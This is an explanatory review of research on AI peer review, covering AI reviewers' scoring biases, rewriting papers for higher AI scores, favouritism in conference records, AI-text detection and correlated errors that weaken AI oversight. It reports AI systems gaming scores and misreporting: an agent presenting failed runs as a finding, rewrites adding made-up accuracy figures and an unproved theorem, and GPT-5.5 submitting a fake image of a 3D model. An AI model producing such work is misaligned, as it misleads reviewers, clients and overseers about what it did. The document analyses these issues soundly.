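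In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra also made a mistake that a similar reviewer might miss. It ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognised the flaw in the set-up, but a reviewer who read only the write-up would have seen a surprising result supported by numbers.

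### Papers about failures and risks

The AI reviewers in the simulated conference also seemed biased against human-written papers that show where existing methods fail, for example by testing models for bias or finding ways around their safety training. Li, Gu and colleagues paired each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from ICLR's human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored the papers about limitations 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek scored them 0.31 points lower.

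This comparison is more convincing than the one between human and machine papers because the papers are matched on human scores, which give an outside measure of quality for both sides. Those scores are still a rough measure. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.14 between two human reviewers' scores for the same paper, in a sample of 60 ICLR papers.

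Revision did not reliably help. Among the human papers that still scored poorly after six rounds, most were about limitations or risks. Their average scores changed as follows:

| Version of the paper | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.60 | 5.70 |
| After 1 revision | 4.85 | 5.80 | 5.70 |
| After 2 revisions | 4.75 | 5.70 | 5.80 |
| After 3 revisions | 4.85 | 5.40 | 6.05 |
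| After 4 revisions | 4.80 | 5.60 | 6.10 |
| After 5 revisions | 4.75 | 5.15 | 5.75 |

The team calls this pattern "inevitable rejection", which is too strong. Under Gemini, the average score passed 6 after the third revision and then fell back. The team also noticed these papers because they were still failing at the end, so their flat scores are partly to be expected. The matched comparison is better evidence of a bias than the failure to improve. Several of these papers had been accepted at ICLR.

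Framing may matter as much as subject. Li, Gu and colleagues counted words such as "failure", "risk" and "bias" in the abstracts. More of these words went with lower scores for human papers but higher scores for machine-written ones. The machine-written abstracts kept a positive tone even when they discussed problems. The researchers suspect that training models to give agreeable answers also makes them prefer upbeat papers, but they did not test this. The count is also crude because it includes common technical words such as "gap" and "sparsity".

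Models also seem less likely to write such papers. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect does not exist, without prompting. Human researchers did so more readily. In an analysis of 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of null results also fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT. The timing does not prove that AI caused the fall, and if it did, writing tools alone could be responsible, rather than AI reviewers.

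If both tendencies are real, they reinforce each other, because models propose fewer studies that might find nothing, and AI reviewers give lower scores to the papers people still write about failures. This would harm AI safety research, where many of the most useful papers report that a safeguard does not work.

### Reviews that resemble one another

One reviewer's taste matters less if other reviewers have different tastes. To test how much AI reviews vary, Baumann and colleagues turned each review into a list of numbers representing its language and content, then measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

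The team started with the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and used Pangram's labels to identify those written entirely by AI. These reviews had an average similarity of 0.486 across different papers, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. The difference was small but appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. It shrank to 0.480 against 0.471 when the team compared reviews of similar length.

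The difference was much larger when the team generated its own reviews of 60 ICLR papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Comparison | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Stock phrases explain part of this similarity. A phrase asking how the method handles something appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews, while no phrase of similar length appeared in even 1% of the human reviews. But the gap within a paper grew when the team looked only at weaknesses and questions, so the summaries are not the main cause. Using one fixed prompt probably made the AI reviews more alike than they would be in practice, where people write their own prompts. The measure also cannot distinguish reviews that make the same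 criticism from reviews that phrase different criticisms in similar ways.

GPT's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for two human reviewers of the same papers. AI and human scores correlated at 0.15, so an AI reviewer agreed with a human about as well as another human did. If the AI reviewers were measuring the same thing as people but with less noise, their scores would correlate with human scores at about √(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26. GPT's scores did, but Claude's correlated at only 0.12. With 60 papers, this is only weak evidence that the models share some standard that people do not.

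Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR acceptance better than AI scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper from the 8,015 with both kinds of review, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Part of the advantage came from the larger number of human reviews, which makes their average less noisy. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. People also made the final decisions, and they may have trusted the human reviews more. Combining all the reviews predicted acceptance best, at 88%, so the AI reviews apparently added some information.

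### Rewriting for a higher score

Both simulations also tested what happens when a model rewrites a paper in order to please an AI reviewer. After one revision, the rejected papers in the simulated conference gained between 0.26 and 0.43 points:

| Reviewer | Human papers, before and after | Machine papers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 to 5.29 | 5.37 to 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.21 to 5.47 | 5.73 to 6.00 |
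| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.77 to 6.04 | 5.65 to 5.92 |

Some of these gains are luck. The papers were revised because they had scored below 6, and some had scored low by chance, so a second review would have raised the average even without changes. The comparison did not include papers that were reviewed again without revision, which would have shown how large this effect is.

Li, Gu and colleagues regard the higher scores as partly earned. For 22 papers, they listed the complaints that appeared in the first reviews but not in the reviews of the revised version. Of these 230 complaints, 56 called for new work, such as extra experiments, which rewriting could not supply. The revisions resolved 81 of the other 174, so AI feedback did fix real problems. But 149 of the 230 complaints, nearly two thirds, disappeared from the reviews although nobody had resolved them, either because the reviewers changed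 their minds at random or because the new wording distracted them.

Every machine-written paper eventually passed. Repetition alone could explain much of this, even if machine papers don't respond especially well to machine feedback. If each paper had a 56% chance of acceptance in each round and the rounds were independent, 99% of papers would be accepted within six rounds without any improvement. Repeated reviews of one paper are not independent, so the true effect of repetition is smaller, but a conference that lets authors resubmit with little effort would still need to allow for it.

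Baumann and colleagues tested rewriting more directly. They had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the text of 60 papers without any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. This increase is larger than the score gap between human and machine papers under any reviewer in the simulated conference.

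GPT reviewers tended to reward the rewriting more than Claude did, which is consistent with same-family preference. But only GPT models did the rewriting, so the GPT reviewers may instead have reacted more to any rewriting. Distinguishing between these explanations would require papers rewritten by Claude.

Most of the changes were stylistic. On average, the rewriting added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than it removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". The team read five of the papers that had gained at least one point and found changes that made some of them less reliable. One had a new section of made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof.

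No blinded human reviewers scored the two versions, so some of the 0.45-point gain may reflect clearer writing that people would also reward. Baumann and colleagues reply that the changes to the text added no new evidence. That is a good reason not to count the gain as better science, although a clearer paper is easier to check.

A single rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues' warning of an "intellectual monoculture" goes beyond this result, because papers can have similar wording without having similar ideas.

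### When the score becomes the target

A simple model shows what goes wrong when people or training programmes pursue a reviewer's score. Let the score of a draft be

*s* = *q* + *w* + *e*,

where *q* is the quality of the research, *w* is the reviewer's reaction to the wording and *e* is luck. Anyone who produces several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting for all three. If the three parts are independent and follow bell curves, the share of the gain in score that is a gain in quality is

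Var(*q*) / [Var(*q*) + Var(*w*) + Var(*e*)],

where Var is the variance of each part across the drafts. With variances of 1, 1 and 2, a quarter of the gain is real. If the drafts differ only in their text, Var(*q*) is close to zero and almost the whole gain comes from wording and luck.

In this model, pursuing the score never makes the research worse, but the score increasingly overstates its quality. The danger is greater when *w* and *q* are not independent, as with the made-up accuracy figures, which raised *w* and lowered *q*.

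For human authors, only some of the steps in this loop have direct support. In experiments, automated rewriting raises AI scores and makes papers more alike. In practice, authors do respond to AI feedback, and the ICML authors who ran new experiments because of it probably improved their papers. The other steps are inferences, namely that many authors will rewrite papers mainly to raise an AI score and that research will become narrower as a result. Both depend on how much weight conferences give to AI scores.

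The loop could run much faster if developers used the scores to train research agents, AI systems that carry out research on their own. A developer would have an agent write many papers, then adjust the agent to produce more of what scores well. A training run can try many thousands of drafts, while an author might try a handful, so it has far more chances to find wording that the reviewer overrates. This effect of training is an inference from the results of Li, Gu and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues, neither of whom trained a model this way. Their agents revised individual papers and learned nothing from one paper to the next.

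Zhao and colleagues used their expert comparisons to build an AI judge whose rankings match the experts' at about 0.78, roughly as well as the experts match one another. They suggest using it to train systems that write literature reviews. Evans describes a model trained on scientists' ratings that predicts those ratings up to 27% better than the best general models. Training on scores from judges like these should be safer than training on scores from an ordinary AI reviewer, because more of the score reflects what experts value.

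But a judge that is accurate on today's systems may be less accurate on newer ones. The Center for AI Safety tested AI judges on the Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 real freelance projects on which people decide whether an AI system's work would satisfy a paying client. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), judges calibrated on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though they still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself. Nobody had trained these systems to score well with the judges, so training on a judge's scores could make the error larger.

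The same project offers some evidence that a loop with an AI critic can improve real work. Claude Fable 5 worked with a second agent that opened its files, checked them against the client's instructions and returned them for revision until it approved them or the budget ran out. Human evaluators accepted 16.1% of the final results, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next best system. 新智元 reports that the Center for AI Safety credits the critic with turning extra spending into better work. But Fable 5 was also a newer model with three times the budget per project, so the critic's own contribution is unknown. The critic could also inspect the work itself, unlike a reviewer who reads only a paper's text.

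## Whether favouritism shows up in real conference records

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked at whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers when real conference decisions are at stake. They used more than 125,000 pairs of a review and the paper it assesses, drawn from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from ICML in 2025. The 74,414 ICLR pairs are the most useful because ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers, whereas the NeurIPS and ICML records consist almost entirely of accepted papers.

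The records do not say which authors and reviewers used AI, so the team had to infer it from the text.

### Estimating AI text from word frequencies

The team used a method that Liang, Izzo and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). The method relies on models' overuse of certain words. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, the conference's first after ChatGPT's release, "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "commendable" 9.8 times.

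The method starts with a set of human texts and a set of AI texts on similar material. For each word *t*, it records the share of human sentences that contain the word, *p*(*t*), and the share of AI sentences that do, *q*(*t*). The probability of a sentence *x* under human writing is then

*P*(*x*) = product of *p*(*t*) over the words in *x* × product of 1 − *p*(*t*) over the words not in *x*.

The same formula with *q*(*t*) gives *Q*(*x*), the probability under AI writing. For a new text with sentences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the method looks for the mixture of the two that fits best, which is the value of α that maximises

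Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)].

For example, suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2.35% of the sentences in a new text, the estimate from that word alone is α = (2.35 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.15.

Sharma and colleagues count a paper or review as AI-assisted if α, the estimated share of AI text in it, is above 0.15. At ICLR 2025, 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews exceeded this threshold. They count the rest as human, although many may contain some AI text.

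Liang and colleagues designed the method for large collections, in which errors on individual sentences average out. A single review has far fewer sentences, so its α is much less certain. Sharma and colleagues also took their word frequencies from text generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and from computer science abstracts, which read differently from reviews.

### The raw result

The average ICLR scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, suggest favouritism:

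| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Some research areas may have both more AI use and higher scores, so the team fitted a regression that controls for area:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × AI paper + β₂ × AI review + β₃ × (AI paper × AI review) + area + error.

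"AI paper" is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, and "AI review" is coded the same way for reviews. Their product is 1 only when both the paper and the review are AI-assisted, so its coefficient, β₃, measures how much more an AI-assisted paper gains from an AI-assisted review than a human paper does.

An AI-assisted review added 0.253 points (β₂) to a human paper's score and 0.629 points to an AI-assisted paper's. The estimated difference, β₃, was 0.376 (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532). AI-assisted papers still scored about 0.6 points below human papers in AI-assisted reviews, compared with an estimated 0.962 points below in human reviews (β₁ = −0.962). Even the raw result shows only that AI-assisted reviews penalised AI-assisted papers less than human reviews did.

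### Two reviews of the same paper

The regression compares different papers, and some may be better than others in ways that research area does not capture. To remove those differences, Sharma and colleagues compared scores within each of 10,945 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and one AI-assisted review. For each paper, they subtracted the average human score from the average AI-assisted score. The mean difference was 0.340 for the 405 AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for the human papers. AI-assisted reviews therefore favoured AI-assisted papers by 0.096 points, about a quarter of the raw result.

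The p-value was 0.058 on a one-sided test, which checks only for favouritism, not its opposite. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.22 for the extra kindness, which excludes the raw figure of 0.376 but includes a modest preference. On the four-point scale for a paper's soundness, the gap was 0.080 (p = 0.029), but one such result is weak evidence because the team tested five kinds of score.

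A gap will also appear without favouritism, even between reviews of the same paper, if AI-assisted reviews are kinder to all weak papers and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. To examine this, the team set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews.

| Score in the review set aside | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | AI-assisted share | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers |
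|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 173 | 2,595 | 6.2% | +0.038 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | 2.4% | +0.082 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | 2.2% | −0.090 |
| 8 or more | 29 | 1,287 | 2.2% | +0.369 |

None of the four gaps is statistically significant. AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points kinder than human reviews to papers in the lowest group, and the difference shrank to almost nothing for better papers. The lowest group contains 52% of the AI-assisted papers but only 28% of the human ones. If the leniency is 0.45 points there and zero elsewhere, it produces an apparent preference of

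0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28) ≈ 0.11 points.

This leniency is enough to explain the whole same-paper gap of 0.096 without any favouritism. But it explains less than a third of the raw gap of 0.376, which Sharma and colleagues attribute mainly to leniency. The rest disappears when the reviews being compared are of the same papers, so it probably comes from differences among the AI-assisted papers. Those that happened to get AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those that got only human ones.

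Other evidence supports the leniency itself. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied ICLR 2024 with a different detector, GPTZero. AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers 0.14 points higher than human reviews on average, and 0.45 points higher when another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score. Among borderline papers matched on topic and on their other scores, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those with only human reviews.

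AI may not cause all of this leniency. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI text was more common in reviews submitted close to the deadline, reviews with low self-reported confidence, and reviews by people who did not reply to rebuttals. Hurried reviewers may avoid harsh scores whether or not they use AI, and comparing reviews of the same paper does not control for differences between reviewers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, found that AI-assisted reviews devote more of their text to summary and less to originality. This could also explain some of the leniency, because a reviewer who pays little attention to originality has one less reason to reject a weak paper.

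### Score compression

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review a sample of 540 ICLR 2025 papers on its own, which removes the human reviewer's influence. It gave nearly every paper a score between 6 and 7, whatever its quality, and this score compression can look like favouritism.

Suppose human reviewers give a paper the score *q*, and an AI reviewer gives it *a* + *bq*. If *b* is 1, the AI reviewer separates good papers from bad ones as sharply as people do. If *b* is 0, it gives every paper the same score. The AI score exceeds the human score by *a* − (1 − *b*)*q*, which is largest for weak papers. If people score AI-assisted papers *D* points lower on average than human papers, the AI reviewer's apparent extra kindness to them is

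(1 − *b*) × *D*.

GPT-4o scored AI-assisted papers 2.248 points higher than human reviewers did, and human-written papers 1.623 points higher. The difference of 0.625 points in favour of AI-assisted papers (p = 0.0018) is much larger than the gap for AI-assisted reviews. But across the ICLR records, human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers about 0.97 points lower than human-written ones. If the sample is typical, GPT-4o gave human-written papers about 6.7 and AI-assisted papers about 6.4, so it still scored human-written papers higher, but by a smaller margin than human reviewers did.

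The formula also predicts that the effect will disappear when the two groups are equally good. Among accepted papers, where human reviewers scored the groups almost equally, GPT-4o's extra leniency was −0.038 points at ICLR. It was 0.025 at NeurIPS and 0.015 at ICML, where the samples were also mostly accepted papers. But GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, which left little room for a preference to appear in its scores, so these results are weak evidence against one.

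Reviewers who use AI help judge papers much better than GPT-4o does alone. Their scores for human-written papers were only about 0.25 points higher than other reviewers' scores, and they still separated strong papers from weak ones. They may correct the model's score, or they may form their own judgement first and use the model only to word the review.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews. Newer models still give high scores. Baumann and colleagues found average scores of 7.3 from GPT-5.1 and 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. But high scores are not necessarily compressed into a narrow range. In the simulated conference, GPT-5.5 matched ICLR's decisions on 80% of clearly good or bad papers, which a reviewer that scored everything alike could not do.

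### AI-assisted metareviews

About 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews exceeded the 15% threshold, so area chairs appear to use AI more than reviewers do. Sharma and colleagues modelled a paper's odds of acceptance, controlling for its research area and the average and spread of its scores. An AI-assisted metareview raised the log-odds by 0.214, which multiplies the odds by 1.24 and would lift a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%.

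The study's 95% interval, 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow to be right. With about 19,000 papers, a model of this kind could not give an interval narrower than about ±0.06. The effect would probably still be above zero with a realistic interval, but its size is less certain than it appears.

When GPT-4o made the decisions itself, it accepted far fewer papers than the area chairs. The team gave it the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, and it accepted 44 (19.1%). The area chairs had accepted 107 (46.5%), including all 44 that GPT-4o accepted. The prompt did not mention a target acceptance rate. GPT-4o may also have misinterpreted the scores, because ICLR's scale labels an 8 as "accept" but reviewers treat it as a very good score.

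There is no sign that area chairs let the model decide, so the results need not conflict. GPT-4o's decisions matched 76.9% of those in human metareviews but only 68.9% of those in AI-assisted ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use AI to write up acceptances, which mostly call for a summary, and explain rejections themselves. Lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use AI. Either pattern would link AI use to acceptance even if the model had no influence on the decision.

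### How much the null result rules out

The data from Sharma and colleagues show that any favouritism in these records is probably much smaller than 0.376 points. They conclude that the apparent favouritism is spurious, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

The quality groups are too small to tell us much more. With about 65 AI-assisted papers in each of the two middle groups, the same-paper comparison would usually miss a true preference of 0.2 points. In these groups, the regression points the other way, with a statistically significant extra kindness of about 0.5. Differences between papers could explain that figure, since a single human review is a rough guide to quality. But a preference would change the most decisions among borderline papers.

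The team also emphasises that the effect disappears among accepted papers. At ICLR the estimate for these papers was 0.134, but the interval, from −0.120 to 0.387, includes both zero and the raw result of 0.376. Looking only at accepted papers can also hide a bias, because the review scores helped decide which papers were accepted. An accepted paper with one harsh review usually has a generous one to offset it, whoever wrote them. Among accepted ICLR papers, even the general leniency of AI-assisted reviews disappears, and they scored human papers 0.051 points lower than human reviews did. The leniency may help only weak papers, or the selection may conceal it.

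The evidence from the other conferences does not clearly rule out favouritism either. Sharma and colleagues' regression for NeurIPS 2025 found that AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers an extra 0.183 points on a six-point scale (95% interval 0.017 to 0.348), although they describe NeurIPS and ICML as showing no effect. General leniency cannot explain the difference, because AI-assisted reviews at that conference did not score human papers any higher. The estimates for NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2025 were also positive, though not significant. One significant result in several tests could be chance, and in only 107 of the NeurIPS 2025 pairs were both the paper and the review AI-assisted.

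Errors in detecting AI text usually make the measured interaction smaller than the true one. Suppose 80% of the papers labelled AI-assisted and 20% of those labelled human are actually AI-assisted, and the same rates hold for reviews. If the errors are random, the true interaction is multiplied by 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) for papers and by 0.6 again for reviews, or by 0.36 in total. A true preference of 0.25 points would then appear as 0.09, close to the same-paper result.

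Errors on this scale are plausible for papers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI editing by late 2024, around the time authors submitted to ICLR 2025. Sharma and colleagues classed only about 3% of that conference's papers as AI-assisted.

Word frequencies can reveal light AI editing across a collection of papers even when they cannot identify which papers were edited. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives the example of the word "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025. Without AI, about 33% would have contained it. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained the word, AI must have edited at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of all abstracts.

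The words typical of AI text also change. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, as developers updated their models and writers learned to avoid the word. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek favour "via" and "beyond" in titles. A detector tuned to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o will therefore miss more AI text each year.

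Newer detectors do not settle the question. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram on reviews of known origin. It recognised 98.3% of fully generated reviews, but labelled as AI-written 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, and the other detector classed 5%. The difference came mostly from reviews that mix human and AI work.

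### Why controlled experiments find a preference

Conference records measure something different from the controlled experiments, in which a model gives the verdict itself, usually on text that a model wrote from start to finish. In the records, a person submits the score, and an AI-assisted paper may be a human study with some paragraphs polished by AI. The records also do not show which model the author and the reviewer each used. A reviewer who used Claude on a paper that GPT-4o had edited would show no same-family preference, and averaging these pairs with matching ones would dilute any such preference.

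In the simulated conference, machine-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human ones. The same-paper interval of −0.02 to 0.22 includes the lower part of that range, so the two results are also compatible in size. A preference for machine prose could also coexist with the low average scores of AI-assisted papers if those papers have weaker content.

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI text received lower scores, and treats this as evidence against models' preference for their own writing. But the averages do not rule out such a preference, because they combine human and AI reviews and do not control for paper quality.

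Any preference for AI-written papers would probably have to come from the text itself, because disclosing AI use does not raise scores. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several models scored 150 papers with different statements about how the authors had used AI. Scores did not change significantly when the statement said AI had helped with the writing, code or research, but some fell, by up to 0.48 points on a 0-to-10 scale, when it said AI agents or an AI author had done the work.

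Conference records contain the least evidence about AI-generated papers, which were rare in 2024 and 2025. Such papers have since become more common, at least in some places. NeurIPS reports that Pangram flagged every segment of 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) to its 2026 position paper track as containing AI writing. The increase matters because ICML 2026 matches authors with reviewers by AI policy, and Sharma and colleagues fear this matching will let in more weak AI-assisted papers.

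A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Kim and colleagues' ICML 2026 data could supply one, because 940 papers had reviews from people randomly assigned to each policy. Splitting those papers by AI use would show whether permission to use AI makes reviewers more favourable to AI-assisted papers, although the policies changed reviewers' behaviour so little that only a large effect would be detectable.

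## Why different models make the same mistakes

A flawed paper can pass two AI reviewers when both miss the same flaw, even if neither favors its style or the model that wrote it.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss a flaw with probability *q* and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is the chance under independence plus the covariance of their misses:

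*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.2, one reviewer misses 20 of every 100 flaws. Adding a second reviewer with independent errors cuts the number missed to 4. If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, 12 flaws get past both, so the second reviewer catches only 8 of the 20 that the first missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general version, which allows the reviewers to have different miss rates:

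*q*₁*q*₂ + ρ√[*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)].

The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. If the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws, the second also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, then 12% of flaws remain undetected. The same 12% remain if the second reviewer misses half of all flaws but ρ is only 0.1.

A similar calculation applies to a panel that averages its scores. If every reviewer's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of *n* reviewers has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. The average of *m* independent reviewers has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

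*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Eight reviewers with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than about 3.3 independent reviewers.

The formula assumes that all reviewers have the same error variance and all pairs the same correlation. In practice, researchers use the average pairwise correlation for ρ. The formula covers only the noise in an average and excludes any bias that all reviewers share on every paper, such as leniency. If one reviewer's objection is enough to stop a paper, the relevant figure is the chance that all *n* miss the flaw, which pairwise correlations do not fully determine.

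### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

The simplest way to measure two models' similarity is to count how often they give the same answer. This is misleading when both are accurate, because two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them even if their errors are unrelated. For two models with 50% accuracy, the figure is only 25%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

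CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂ on the correct option, and each question has *k* options, it is

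*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracies would. For example, suppose two models give the same answer to 90% of four-option questions. If both are 90% accurate, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, and CAPA is 0.46. If both are 50% accurate, chance agreement is 0.333, and CAPA is 0.85. An older measure, error consistency, treats any two wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them as agreement only if they are the same.

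Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The team measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models tend to resemble a strong judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

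In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Qwen2.5-72B may have favored a model from its own family, but shared errors could also explain the result.

The team also sorted 130 downloadable models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, so the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

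Better reviewers can miss fewer flaws together even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose each reviewer's miss rate, *q*, falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the correlation between their misses, ρ, doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of flaws that both reviewers miss falls from 8.8% to 6.4%, but the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches also falls, from 56% to 36%.

A weakness of the measure is that it calculates chance agreement as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. A more accurate model may rule out the absurd options and, when it errs, pick only the most plausible wrong answer. Two such models would often choose the same wrong answer, even if they had nothing else in common.

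### Which models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found shared errors in nearly every pair. They used answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When both models in a pair answered a HELM question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

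The team used a regression to find what predicts this agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture was often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, and agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The two best models from different companies could therefore be more correlated than two mediocre models from one company.

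Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. An organiser who relied on company names would have treated them as independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also had individual models judge the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted mistakes that it shared with them. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. If AI reviewers behave the same way, they will accept some false results and reject some correct but surprising ones.

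### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models may also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose every reviewer catches the easier half of all flaws and misses 40% of the harder half, independently of the others. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall, but two reviewers both miss 0.5 × 0.4² = 8% of flaws, instead of the 4% expected if all flaws were equally hard. Their misses have a correlation of 0.25 even though the reviewers share only the task.

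Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. The team borrowed a formula from educational testing:

probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The team then measured the correlation that the formula did not explain. The remaining correlations were strongly positive when the formula left out difficulty. Adding difficulty shrank them substantially and made some slightly negative.

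This does not prove that the models err independently. The formula infers difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a set of hard questions. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much of their training in common, the correlation between the models almost disappeared, but it returned as the team added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough formula can explain away any pattern of agreement.

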